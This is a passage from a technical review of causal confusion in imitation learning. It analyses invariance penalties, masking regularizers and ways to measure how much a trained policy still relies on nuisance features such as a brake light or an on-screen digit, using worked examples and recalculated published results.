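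Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, exploits this kind of disagreement. It looks for features on which one and the same predictor is the best possible in every environment, where an environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the penalized form as

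min over Φ and β: (1/E) Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β Rₑ(Φ, β)‖² ]

Here E is the number of environments, Rₑ the error in environment e, Φ the features and β the weights on them. The gradient is zero when no small change to β would reduce the error in that environment. The common implementation, IRMv1, fixes β as a single multiplier of 1 on the output. Its penalty is positive if scaling the output up or down would reduce the error in any environment.

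For the steering policy, the gradient in a car with dial noise v is

2[2w_x² + 2w_x w_z + (1 + v)w_z² − w_x − w_z]

The penalty can be zero in both cars only if v·w_z² is the same in both, and since v differs, w_z must be zero. The camera's weight is then 0.5. A camera weight of zero would also satisfy the condition, but it has a higher error. The penalty therefore selects the camera-only policy without a label identifying the nuisance feature.

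That is the limit as λ grows without bound. The table gives the weights for finite values of λ, along with the error in use, again measured after the dial has failed.

| λ | Weight on camera | Weight on dial | Training error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

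At λ = 100 the policy already has a lower error than it had at any dropout rate, where the lowest was about 0.86. λ has to be so large because the two dials are so alike. The gradient for least squares is only about 0.07 in size, and the penalty squares it. Error on held-out demonstrations from the same two cars would also be lowest at λ = 0, so an engineer would need a third car to choose λ sensibly.

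### When the environments do not expose the nuisance feature

If both dials have a noise variance of 0.1, the two conditions become one equation, and the least-squares weights satisfy it exactly. The penalty is then zero and has no effect, however large λ is. The same problem arises with a brake light, which comes on under braking in every car. Recordings from ten cities would vary the weather and the buildings but not that correlation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), on text classification, calls variation between environments crucial to IRM and creates it by building training sets with different strengths of correlation.

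With too few environments, a policy can also avoid a penalty while relying on nuisance features that vary. Suppose each car has two dials with independent noise. The first has a noise variance of 0.1 in one car and 0.3 in the other, and the second has the reverse. A policy that used either dial alone would be penalized. But the average of the two dials has a noise variance of (0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.1 in both cars, so it is as good as the original dial and perfectly stable. A policy that uses this average has a training error of 0.083 and no penalty, so IRM selects it over the camera-only policy. If both dials then fail together, so that their average varies as before but is unrelated to the road, the error returns to 1.61.

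Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a linear classification model with unlimited data. The best solution under IRM ignores the nuisance features if and only if there are more environments than nuisance dimensions. Otherwise, some solution that uses those features satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower error than the invariant predictor, which ignores them. There can even be a solution that uses only the nuisance features and has lower error than the invariant predictor in every environment where those features correlate strongly enough with the label. A camera image may have hundreds of nuisance dimensions, and few robotics teams record in hundreds of deliberately different settings.

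For nonlinear models, extra environments help less than this count suggests. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training environments and all the features elsewhere. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, and its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like a model trained without the penalty, and its accuracy can fall close to zero if the correlation reverses. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well under the IRM objective, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

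*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features when training environments are limited. It proposes extrapolating the penalty across data distributions, which in effect adds artificial environments.

### Invariance penalties for policies

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, apply the idea to cloning with a different penalty. Their method, ICIL, trains a classifier to identify which environment an observation came from using the policy's features, and trains the encoder to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. A separate encoder for each environment captures the information specific to it. The two sets of features together must predict the next observation while sharing as little information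 as possible. A further penalty keeps the policy close to situations the expert visited.

ICIL needs at least two environments that differ in their nuisance features but have the same distribution of causes. If one city has more pedestrians than another, pedestrians help identify the city, so the penalty pushes the encoder to discard them even though they are a cause.

The control tests included three small tasks (Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander) with extra inputs that were scaled copies of some of the state variables. The multiplier was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and a random number between −1 and 1 in testing. ICIL consistently earned higher rewards than the other methods, with between 1 and 20 demonstrations per environment. Bica and colleagues also added the IRMv1 penalty to four existing imitation methods, including plain cloning. In general, this did not improve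 performance and made training less stable.

The results were much the same with hospital records, where the policy decides whether to put an intensive-care patient on a ventilator. A planted variable matched the doctor's decision 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 80% of the time in testing. Adding IRMv1 raised the accuracy of plain cloning from 0.783 to 0.791 but lowered the accuracy of the other three methods. ICIL reached 0.855.

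A policy that always did the opposite of the planted variable would be right 85% of the time in training and 20% in testing. Cloning was right 78% of the time in testing, which suggests that it relied on the variable only in part and that the confusion was fairly mild. The experiment also had no feedback loop, since the policy only had to match recorded decisions.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, obtained better results from IRMv1 by applying its penalty to a different component, the discriminator. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The penalty is meant to discourage the discriminator from relying on irrelevant differences between the two, as it otherwise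 could. On four simulated robots, with two imitation methods and two learning algorithms, the average reward was higher with the penalty in all 16 comparisons. For one combination on the four-legged Ant, it rose from 2,163 to 4,291.

However, these tasks had no planted nuisance feature, and a penalty that only stabilized the discriminator would also help. Ovinnikov and Buhmann also tested the penalty on a navigation task whose experts took different intermediate routes. The penalized version did better than the unpenalized one in 16 of the 32 combinations of method, penalty strength and number of discriminator updates in their table, which is the number expected by chance. This doesn't support the "consistent positive effect" they report.

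They also argue that IRMv1 needs no explicit environment labels. In the steering example, IRMv1 would fail without these labels, because the least-squares fit has a penalty of exactly zero on the pooled data. *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that avoids labels by borrowing from work on adversarial robustness.

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) creates varied training data by filming scenes from several viewpoints while the robot stays still. It adds losses that favour representations unaffected by camera position, lighting and stray objects. Engineers can film as much variation as they want this way, but only in the factors they think to vary.

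Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, look for variation inside a single set of demonstrations. Their premise is that a policy should respond in the same way to the same small change in nearby states. If moving a banana doesn't affect how the robot closes a coffee machine in one state, it shouldn't in the next. For each state s they compute

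A(s) = J(s)ᵀ M J(s)

where J(s) is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the inputs and M sets how much each part of the action counts. Directions in which A(s) is zero are changes that the policy ignores, to a first approximation. The method, InneR, averages A over groups of similar states and penalizes the smallest eigenvalues of the average, which are all zero only when the states in a group ignore the same directions.

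In three tasks on a real robot arm, InneR raised a diffusion policy's average success rate from 18% to 57% without more data. In simulation, it made policies more robust to irrelevant inputs, whereas penalties that shrink the policy's overall sensitivity often did worse than plain behavior cloning. The experiments gave the policy measured object positions, so they don't show how well InneR would work with raw images.

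InneR rewards consistency, but a policy can be perfectly consistent in relying on a nuisance feature. The least-squares steering policy gives the dial a weight of 0.833 in every state, so its matrix A is the same everywhere, the smaller of A's two eigenvalues is zero, and InneR would not change the policy.

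## How much reliance remains after regularization?

A regularized policy that beats plain cloning in a confounded game may rely less on the nuisance feature, or it may just play the game better. Suppose a cloned policy scores 80 in the ordinary game and 70 when experimenters add a nuisance feature, while a regularized policy scores 100 and 90. The regularizer has raised both scores by 20 points, but adding the nuisance feature still lowers the score by 10 points.

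Estimating residual reliance, the dependence on nuisance features that remains after regularization, therefore requires each method's score with and without the added feature. Two sets of published tables contain both scores. The losses and shares below are calculated from those tables.

### What the digit costs in 27 games

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports mean human-normalized scores over eight training runs for 27 Atari games, each with and without a white digit that shows the previous action.

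| Method | Without digit | With digit | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 82.0% | 73.2% | 8.8 | 89% |
| Dropout | 91.5% | 79.0% | 12.5 | 86% |
| DropBlock | 99.0% | 91.7% | 7.3 | 93% |
| Cutout | 75.0% | 69.5% | 5.5 | 93% |
| RandomShift | 91.7% | 88.1% | 3.6 | 96% |
| OREO | 114.9% | 105.6% | 9.3 | 92% |

When the digit appears, OREO loses slightly more points than cloning but keeps a slightly larger share of its score. Its lead over cloning is 32.4 points with the digit and 32.9 without it, so practically all of the gain is already present in games that don't have it. Ordinary dropout's lead over cloning shrinks more, from 9.5 points to 5.8.

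RandomShift loses the least, perhaps because moving the image by a few pixels makes a small digit harder to read. We can't confirm this explanation from the tables.

Because a few games dominate these means, another useful measure is the share of the raw score kept in each game, averaged across games. This average must exclude DemonAttack, because the table lists OREO's score in the unmodified game as 0.0. That is probably an error or a failed set of runs, since cloning scored 238.8 there. Over the other 26 games, cloning and OREO both keep 94% on average.

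That tie is less informative than it looks, because the difference between the two methods varies a lot from game to game. If we treat the games as a random sample, the average difference is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Cloning lost only 6%, so OREO could have removed most of that loss or nearly doubled it, and we couldn't distinguish the two from these tables. The tables contain no evidence that OREO reduces reliance on the digit, but the test is weak because the digit did so little damage.

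### The same digit with human players

The digit lowered scores much more in the experiments of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, whose demonstrations came from people. Across the thirteen games with usable scores in both sets of tables, cloning kept 94% of its score when it imitated Park and colleagues' DQN agent and 74% when it imitated people. One possible reason is that people hold the joystick in one direction for many frames, so their previous action predicts the next one very well. The two experiments also used different training settings, which may account for some of the difference.

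Results on the game Qbert show that a higher score with the digit doesn't necessarily mean a smaller loss from adding it. Adding the digit cut cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, OREO's from 10,085 to 4,508, and GABRIL's from 9,306 to 5,840. With the digit, OREO scored 25% higher than cloning, but it lost more points (5,577 against 5,049) and kept only a slightly larger share of its score (45% against 42%). GABRIL, the weaker of the two regularizers without the digit, lost 3,466 points and kept 63% of its score.

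The next table shows averages over all 15 games. A method's gain is its improvement over the cloning score in the same version of the game.

| Method | Mean gain, without digit | Mean gain, with digit | Mean share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| ViSaRL | −11.8% | −1.4% | 78% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% | 75% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 69% |
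| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |
| OREO + GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 76% |

OREO and GABRIL both improve on cloning by 13.0% in the unmodified games. In the games with the digit, GABRIL's gain doubles and OREO's falls slightly. The doubling is the clearest evidence in either set of tables that a regularizer reduced reliance on the digit as well as improving play in general.

GABRIL kept a larger share than cloning in 13 of the 15 games, and OREO did so in eight, about what chance would give. GABRIL's average advantage is 8 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 13 if the games are treated as a random sample. OREO's average is −1, with a range of −7 to 4. Cloning lost 30% here, so this test is much stricter than the one on the 27 games, and it suggests that a large effect of OREO on reliance on the digit is unlikely.

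GABRIL still lost 22% of its score, nearly three quarters of what cloning lost. This happened although the method was given information about where the relevant objects were, and the players had no reason to look at the digit.

A high share in the last column is good evidence of lower reliance only when the score without the digit is also high, because a policy that plays badly in the ordinary game has fewer points to lose. ViSaRL kept as large a share of its score as GABRIL but played worse than cloning in both versions of the game.

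### Why these losses are only rough estimates

The losses come from two policies trained separately, one on frames with the digit and one on frames without it. The policies may differ in more than their use of the digit.

The digit can also help. Cloning scored higher with it in eight of Park and colleagues' 27 games, and OREO did in nine. In KungFuMaster the cloned policy's score rose from 12,901 to 15,075, a gain much larger than the standard deviation of 276 between runs with the digit. These policies saw a single frame at a time, which doesn't show the direction of movement. The previous action, which the digit shows, may have supplied some of that information. When the digit helps, a policy can rely heavily on it without scoring lower, so a small drop in score doesn't prove that reliance is small.

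Unmodified games also have nuisance features, such as the score in Pong. OREO may reduce reliance on these, so some of its gain in unmodified games may come from reducing causal confusion. Park and colleagues interpret their results this way, and the Pong figures offer some support. With the score visible, cloning reached 3.7 points in their 27-game comparison and OREO reached 12.5. A cloned policy trained without the score reached 15.9 on the same screens. OREO therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the two cloned policies, although nothing in its training identified the score as irrelevant. This is an optimistic estimate of how much reliance it removed, because OREO also improves play in other ways.

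Shares of raw scores can also mislead because random play earns points in many games. In Park and colleagues' tables, cloning's DemonAttack score fell from 238.8 to 157.2, which is 66% of the original score. If random play earned 150 points, the part of the score that reflects skill would have fallen from 88.8 to 7.2, or 8% of its original value. Human-normalized scores avoid this problem because they subtract the random-play score.

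Training runs vary too, and Park and colleagues' table for the unmodified games gives no standard deviations, so the result for any single game is weak evidence. When they added the digit to Qbert, OREO's score rose from 5,763 to 6,966, but in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' version of the experiment it fell by more than half.

### Changing only the nuisance feature

A more direct test keeps one trained policy and one frame, changes the digit, and checks whether the action changes. Over N frames, the share of changed actions is

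R = (1/N) Σ 1[π(oᵢ) ≠ π(oᵢ′)]

where oᵢ′ is the frame oᵢ with a different digit, π(o) is the policy's most probable action, and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This turns the definition of robustness by intervention into a number. If plain cloning changed its action in 400 of 1,000 frames and a regularized policy in 250, the regularizer would have left 62.5% of the reliance in place by this measure. A finer version would compare the probabilities of all the actions, since a digit can shift them without changing which one is highest.

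For continuous actions, one measures how far the action moves when the nuisance feature changes. In the steering example, turning the dial by one unit changes the steering by 0.833 with least squares, 0.385 with dropout at p = 0.5 and 0.087 at p = 0.9. But at p = 0.9, a one-unit change in the camera reading changes the steering by only 0.046, so the dial still has almost twice the effect of the camera. To test reliance, the experimenter therefore also needs to change the cause while holding the nuisance feature fixed.

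The choice of replacement also matters. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) distinguish changes that alter only the pixels from changes to the game's state, which yield images the game could produce. They warn that a network's response to a pixel-only change may not be well defined. Replacing one valid digit with another is safer than erasing it, because a policy trained with a digit in every frame has never seen an empty corner. In Pong, some of the cloned policy's collapse on screens without the score could likewise come from the unfamiliar black patch. But the policy trained on blanked screens coped with a visible score, so unfamiliar input doesn't ruin every policy.

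One weakness of counting changed actions is that it treats all frames alike. A car that relies on the dashboard light in only 1% of frames may do so in exactly those frames where a pedestrian steps out. Measuring the harm requires running the policy with the correct digit and again with a random or fixed one, then comparing the returns. Because the policy is the same in both runs, differences in training can't explain the result.

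Atrey and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Their agents had learned by reinforcement learning, without any regularizer against causal confusion. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that let them set the game's internal state, to change only the displayed score. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. They recorded 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early. The resets and random numbers did the most harm, and these were the two changes that broke the score's steady progression. The agent had therefore come to depend on the displayed score, which has no effect on the rules of the game.

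The same procedure would work for OREO and GABRIL without new training. Neither set of tables above includes such a test, so the estimates here have to come from differences in score.

### Predictable actions and hidden information

Researchers on the copycat problem have measured reliance in two other ways. One is the error of a small network that predicts a policy's next action from its earlier ones. A low error suggests copying. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* reports this error before and after regularization. It concludes that the method successfully addresses the problem, because both the error and the reward rose on every task. The table gives each error as a percentage of the expert's, alongside the share of the reward gap that the regularizer closed.

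| Robot | Prediction error, plain clone | Prediction error, regularized | Reward gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12% | 26% | 53% |
| Humanoid | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| Reacher | 22% | 205% | 19% |
| Walker2d | 19% | 124% | 38% |
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 55% | 83% |

The two measures changed in the same direction but by different amounts. On Humanoid, the prediction error rose more than sevenfold, but the reward barely changed. On HalfCheetah, the regularized policy came close to the expert's reward, though its actions remained much more predictable than the expert's. On Reacher, the regularized policy's prediction error was twice the expert's, yet most of the reward gap remained. Since an error equal to the expert's (100%) would already suggest no copying, a higher error probably means that the actions have become erratic for some other reason, which could hide any copying that remains.

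The other measure is a probe, a network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. In Hopper, adding the features learned by training against the adversary of Wen and colleagues did not measurably improve the probe's predictions, and its error was slightly higher with them than without them. An ideal probe could ignore useless inputs, so extra features should never increase its error. The difference is within the variation between runs, but it is a reminder that a probe can miss information that is present.

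A probe also can't show whether the policy uses the information in its features. Wen and colleagues ran the probe on a version of their method without the information bottleneck, but the predictability figures are for the full method. On Hopper, the probe found almost no excess information in the first policy, while the second was still far more predictable than the expert.

### Attention maps

The activation maps for OREO and GABRIL are weak evidence of what a policy relies on, because its last layers still determine how much each part of the image affects the action. Suppose the activation is 10 over an approaching car and 1 over the digit, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. The car then contributes 0.1 to the output and the digit contributes 1, so the digit determines the action even though the car is ten times brighter on the map.

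Even maps that track the output more closely can mislead. In the Amidar experiment, Atrey and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the image affects the network's output. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which correctly suggested that the score mattered. But the maps stayed much the same under all four changes to the score, while the reward fell by different amounts. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was statistically insignificant in all but one case, so the maps alone would not have shown which changes were harmful.

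Researchers who used saliency maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents seldom tested their explanations further. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 such claims from 11 papers and found additional or more direct experimental evidence for only three. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by intervention.

GABRIL's maps raise an extra difficulty because its penalty directly trains the map that Banayeeanzade and colleagues display. In their driving examples, the activity covers an oncoming bicycle and the road the car is about to enter, whereas the plain clone's map is hard to interpret. This shows that the penalty worked as intended on those frames. But a network can match the gaze map closely and still weakly encode the digit, and the layers after the map can amplify that signal.

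## Under what conditions does reliance on nuisance features persist?

Suppose the brake light in a driving recording is on in exactly the frames where a pedestrian is in the road. A policy that brakes for the light and one that brakes for the pedestrian then take the same action in every frame, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The other conditions under which reliance persists are mostly weaker versions of this one, or they prevent training from using evidence that is in the data.

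### When the data can't decide

Write c for the cause and n for the nuisance feature, coded so that n = c in every recorded frame. Take any rule f that turns a reading into action probabilities, and build two policies from it, π_c(o) = f(c) and π_n(o) = f(n). Since cᵢ = nᵢ in every frame i, both policies give the expert's action the same probability in every frame, and so L(π_c) = L(π_n). With a penalty Ω of strength λ, the two training objectives differ by

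[L(π_c) + λΩ(π_c)] − [L(π_n) + λΩ(π_n)] = λ[Ω(π_c) − Ω(π_n)]

The data don't distinguish between the policies, so the choice depends only on the penalty, and therefore on whatever assumption was built into it. This remains true with a million frames, and with held-out frames from the same expert.

A penalty that applies equally to both features doesn't favor either policy and usually produces a mixture of the two. If the camera and the dial in the steering example both read the correct angle exactly, a weak ridge penalty gives each a weight of 0.5. When the dial fails, the mixture's error is 0.5, compared with 0 for the camera alone and 2 for the dial alone.

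De Haan and colleagues prove, conversely, that a learned causal model must have the right causal graph if it correctly predicts what the expert would do under every intervention on the features. When an intervention sets all the features, the only ones still associated with the expert's action are those that influence it, so two models that agree on every intervention must agree on which features those are. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies.

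Three things can help distinguish a nuisance feature from the feature it correlates with in recorded data: frames in which the two disagree, environments in which their relation changes, and outside knowledge of which one is the nuisance. Disagreements help only in proportion to how often they occur. In the brake recording from the first section, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in 2 of 600 frames. A policy that follows this rule and gives a probability of 0.99 to the action it selects has an average loss only about 0.015 higher than an equally confident policy that is always right. If the penalty λΩ is larger for the pedestrian policy by more than this difference, regularized training would still favor the policy that uses the light.

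### When the nuisance feature is the better predictor

In fog, the camera may show the pedestrian poorly while the dashboard stays clear. The data then distinguish the two features, but the dashboard, which is the wrong one to rely on, is the better predictor. Uniform dropout can't correct this, as the noisy camera example showed.

Some of this reliance isn't a defect of training. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that even the statistically optimal classifier may use the less reliable of two correlated features, so they count only the reliance beyond that optimum as bias. In Bombari and Mondelli's simulations, at a fixed penalty, making the spurious feature simpler or more strongly correlated with the core feature increased reliance on it and lowered error on data from the training distribution.

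A targeted regularizer avoids this condition, but it can make the policy fit its training data less well. Always masking the dial raised the steering policy's training error from 0.083 to 0.50, which is worthwhile only if the dial's reading will become unreliable in use.

### When the nuisance feature is easier to learn

A network may ignore the better predictor because it learns a weaker one first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which each feature's difficulty can be measured exactly, by the number of thresholds a classifier needs to separate the two classes. A simple feature needs one threshold, while a complex feature, on which the classes alternate in five or seven bands, needs four or six.

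When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one, even when there were 249 complex features. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the ranking of examples to chance, while shuffling all the complex features left it perfect. The result also held with L2 regularization and with dropout.

Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still gave 100%. The networks fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples but got only 94% to 95% right on new ones, and they still ignored the complex features. A grid search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, with the best network picked by validation accuracy, did not change this. Validation accuracy would have favored a network that used the complex features, but training did not find one, so better model selection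 would not have solved the problem.

One explanation is that learning an easy nuisance feature shrinks the gradient available for learning other features. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's output in the direction of the right answer, the slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5. Once an easy feature has pushed m to 5 on most examples, those examples provide about 1/75 of their original gradient for learning anything else. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, (λ/2)ŷ², so that learning one feature interferes less with learning another.

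Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that this remedy can fail. They split a network's output into components that the network learns at different speeds. The error in each component shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t the training time and κ the component's eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the network responds to it. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the core feature's, 63% of the core feature's error remains when the shortcut's error has fallen to 1% of its initial value.

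More training would close that gap in speed, but it doesn't equalize the final weights. Lim and colleagues model the data as clusters, where large clusters contain the examples that follow the shortcut and small ones the exceptions. For a linear network with squared loss and cluster centres at right angles, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

πr / (v + πr²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, r the distance of its centre from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. Take r = 1 and shares of 95% and 5%. With v = 0.5 the weights are 0.66 and 0.09, a ratio of about seven. With v = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.83, almost equal. Lim and colleagues also show that shortcut features can still dominate the decision when a penalty such as spectral decoupling keeps the outputs small.

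This qualifies a result of Hermann and colleagues, who call a feature "available" if a network can extract it easily. They proved that availability biases networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind, but not linear networks. Their proof assumes the variance is small, and in that case Lim's imbalance nearly disappears. In their experiments, linear models were relatively unbiased, and the bias grew with depth.

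These experiments used classifiers, so they don't show how much of a policy's failure comes from the nuisance feature being easier to learn. But the mechanism fits the brake light, which is one lamp in a fixed place, while pedestrians vary in shape, size and position. The condition no longer applies if a targeted regularizer actually hides the easy feature. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

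### When one feature carries both

Random masking requires a part of the input that contains the nuisance feature n but not the cause c, so that it can be hidden. Suppose the policy instead receives u = (c + n)/√2 and v = (c − n)/√2. If c and n nearly always agree, v is nearly always zero and u carries both. Hiding u then removes the cause as well as the nuisance feature, while hiding v removes almost nothing.

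De Haan and colleagues tested such mixing in the confounded MountainCar task by rotating its three-number state in a fixed, random direction. Their method trains one policy under random masks and then searches for the mask that works best in use. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the search used 30 trial episodes, and from −140 to −165 when it used 20 queries to the expert. Shah and colleagues also rotated their inputs, but their networks still used only the simple feature, since a network can undo mixing that a mask can't.

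The same happens in OREO when a small codebook assigns one code to two objects. A targeted mask doesn't help here because no single input or code contains only the nuisance feature. A penalty on information can still work. PALR, for example, requires the recorded values of the previous action but not their location in the image.

### When several features carry the nuisance

The driver's last action shows in the brake light, the speedometer, the tilt of the car and the motion between frames, so hiding one of these cues leaves the others visible.

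OREO drops each code independently with probability p. Suppose the cause has one code and the nuisance feature has k codes, each of which reveals it completely. A mask trains the policy to use the cause alone only if it keeps the cause's code and drops all k nuisance codes, which happens with probability (1 − p)pᵏ. With four nuisance codes and p = 0.5, that probability is 1 in 32.

| Nuisance codes | Only the cause visible, p = 0.5 | Only the nuisance visible, p = 0.5 | Only the cause visible, best p |
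|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% (p = 0.50) |
| 2 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 14.8% (p = 0.67) |
| 4 | 3.1% | 46.9% | 8.2% (p = 0.80) |
| 10 | 0.05% | 49.95% | 3.5% (p = 0.91) |

A higher drop probability p helps, but not enough. If the nuisance feature has four codes and the cause has one, masks that show only the nuisance feature outnumber those that show only the cause by 15 to 1 at p = 0.5. As p rises, this ratio falls toward 4 to 1, the ratio of nuisance codes to cause codes.

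Networks also tend to rely on features that take up more of the input. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, and when the difference in size was large enough, it did so even if the larger shape's colour was the less reliable predictor. The small size of the white digit in the confounded Atari games may be one reason it did so little damage in Park and colleagues' experiments, and a larger nuisance feature, such as a dashboard or a whole background, could do more.

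A targeted mask prevents reliance on the previous action only if someone lists every input that carries information about it. Penalties on the policy's internal representation again have the advantage, because they apply to that information whichever input it came from. But they have to act on everything the final layers receive, and the measure of leakage has to be good enough to detect the information there.

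### When the nuisance feature is also useful

Spencer and colleagues note that a policy often needs its past actions for smooth control or to handle hysteresis, where the right action depends on what the agent was already doing. For example, a car halfway through a lane change should usually finish it, but in the same traffic, a car still in its own lane might do better to stay there. The previous action is therefore a cause of the right action in some frames and a nuisance feature in others.

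A regularizer that removes the feature everywhere cannot be right both in frames where the past matters and in frames where it doesn't. Wen and colleagues condition on the current action, which preserves the information that successive actions share. This only partly solves the problem, because the policy must still learn when the past matters, and it has little evidence for this if the demonstrations contain few frames in which continuing the previous action is wrong.

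### Models that can fit every example

A large network can fit the exceptions to a nuisance rule without learning the cause. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that making a model much larger than necessary to fit its training data can raise the error on minority groups, such as examples that contradict the spurious correlation, even while average error falls. They trace this to a bias towards solutions that memorize fewer examples.

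The brake recording shows how that bias could work in a policy. An hour at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames, and the light rule is wrong on 120 of them. If the network misreads the road in 5% of frames, a policy based on the road alone would have to memorize 1,800. A policy that follows the light can fit the recording perfectly by memorizing only the 120 exceptions, but those memorized frames don't help on a new road.

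Sagawa and colleagues found that the standard correction, giving the exceptions more weight in the loss, fails in very large models, probably because a memorized example has almost no loss left for the weight to multiply. Discarding examples from the majority did work. In the brake recording, though, keeping equal numbers of frames where the light rule is right and wrong would leave 4 frames out of every 600. Discarding examples is also a targeted method, since someone has to know which frames are exceptions.

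The implicit ridge penalty that Bombari and Mondelli found in very wide networks equals 2ρd/n, where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs in each of the core and spurious parts, and ρ a measure of how nonlinear the units are. Doubling the number of examples therefore halves this penalty, provided the network still has many more hidden units than there are examples. Widening the network further doesn't change the implicit penalty, but it shrinks the effect of an explicit penalty in proportion to the number of hidden units, so a λ that works in a small network can have almost no effect in a large one. Memorization can't be the whole explanation either, because the imbalance in Lim's formula is present in the best linear solution even with unlimited data.

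### When mistakes feed the nuisance feature

A policy's remaining reliance on nuisance features can grow through feedback. How much it grows depends on whether the expert visited the situations that the policy's mistakes produce. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes on this basis, assuming unlimited data.

In the easy regime, the class of policies contains the expert's own policy, so training can drive the error ε to zero and there is nothing to amplify. In the other two, some error is unavoidable. The "Goldilocks" regime is the milder of them, because the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. If no situation is more than C times as frequent for the learner as for the expert, and a single wrong action costs at most u, the extra cost over T steps is at most

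min(TCuε, T²ε)

In the hard regime there are situations the expert never visits, C is infinite, and only the T²ε bound is left.

The brake light example can fall in either of the last two regimes. In the recording, one frame in 600, the first frame of each stop, requires braking while the light is off. A car that copies the light never brakes, so it is in that situation for 30 frames in 600, ignoring the collision. This is 30 times as often as in the recording, so C = 30. With ε = 2/600, T = 600 and u = 1, the bound is 60 wrong frames a minute, and the actual number is 30. Without feedback, the expected number would be two. If the light instead came on in the same frame as the brake, the expert's data would contain no frame that requires braking while the light is off, and the problem would be in the hard regime.

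Regularization can itself contribute to ε. Spencer and colleagues list it, along with partial observability and the limits of optimization, among the things that can stop a policy from matching the expert. It helps if it also keeps the policy closer to situations the expert visited. In the Goldilocks bound, a regularizer that doubles ε has to cut C by more than half to be worth using.

They also found that several common imitation benchmarks fall in the easy regime, where plain cloning with a flexible enough policy does very well. A regularizer's success on such a benchmark, particularly with few demonstrations, is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the hard regime. A targeted regularizer that hides the brake light prevents the policy's past braking from influencing its next action through the light, but errors in steering or speed still take the car onto unfamiliar roads.

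### Would stronger regularization finish the job?

A uniform regularizer suppresses the cause along with the nuisance feature, so strengthening it may not end reliance on the nuisance feature. Scores in Park and colleagues' experiments rose with each increase in the drop probability up to 0.75, the highest value they tried. But if the cause and the nuisance feature had one code each, OREO with a drop probability of 0.9 would hide both in 81% of masks, show only the cause in 9%, and show only the nuisance feature in another 9%.

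A strong ridge penalty removes reliance on nuisance features only by shrinking the model's whole output. In Bombari and Mondelli's experiments, reliance kept rising as the penalty λ increased, up to about 1 on Gaussian data and about 10 on coloured digits, so eliminating it requires a penalty well beyond the point where ordinary accuracy starts to fall.

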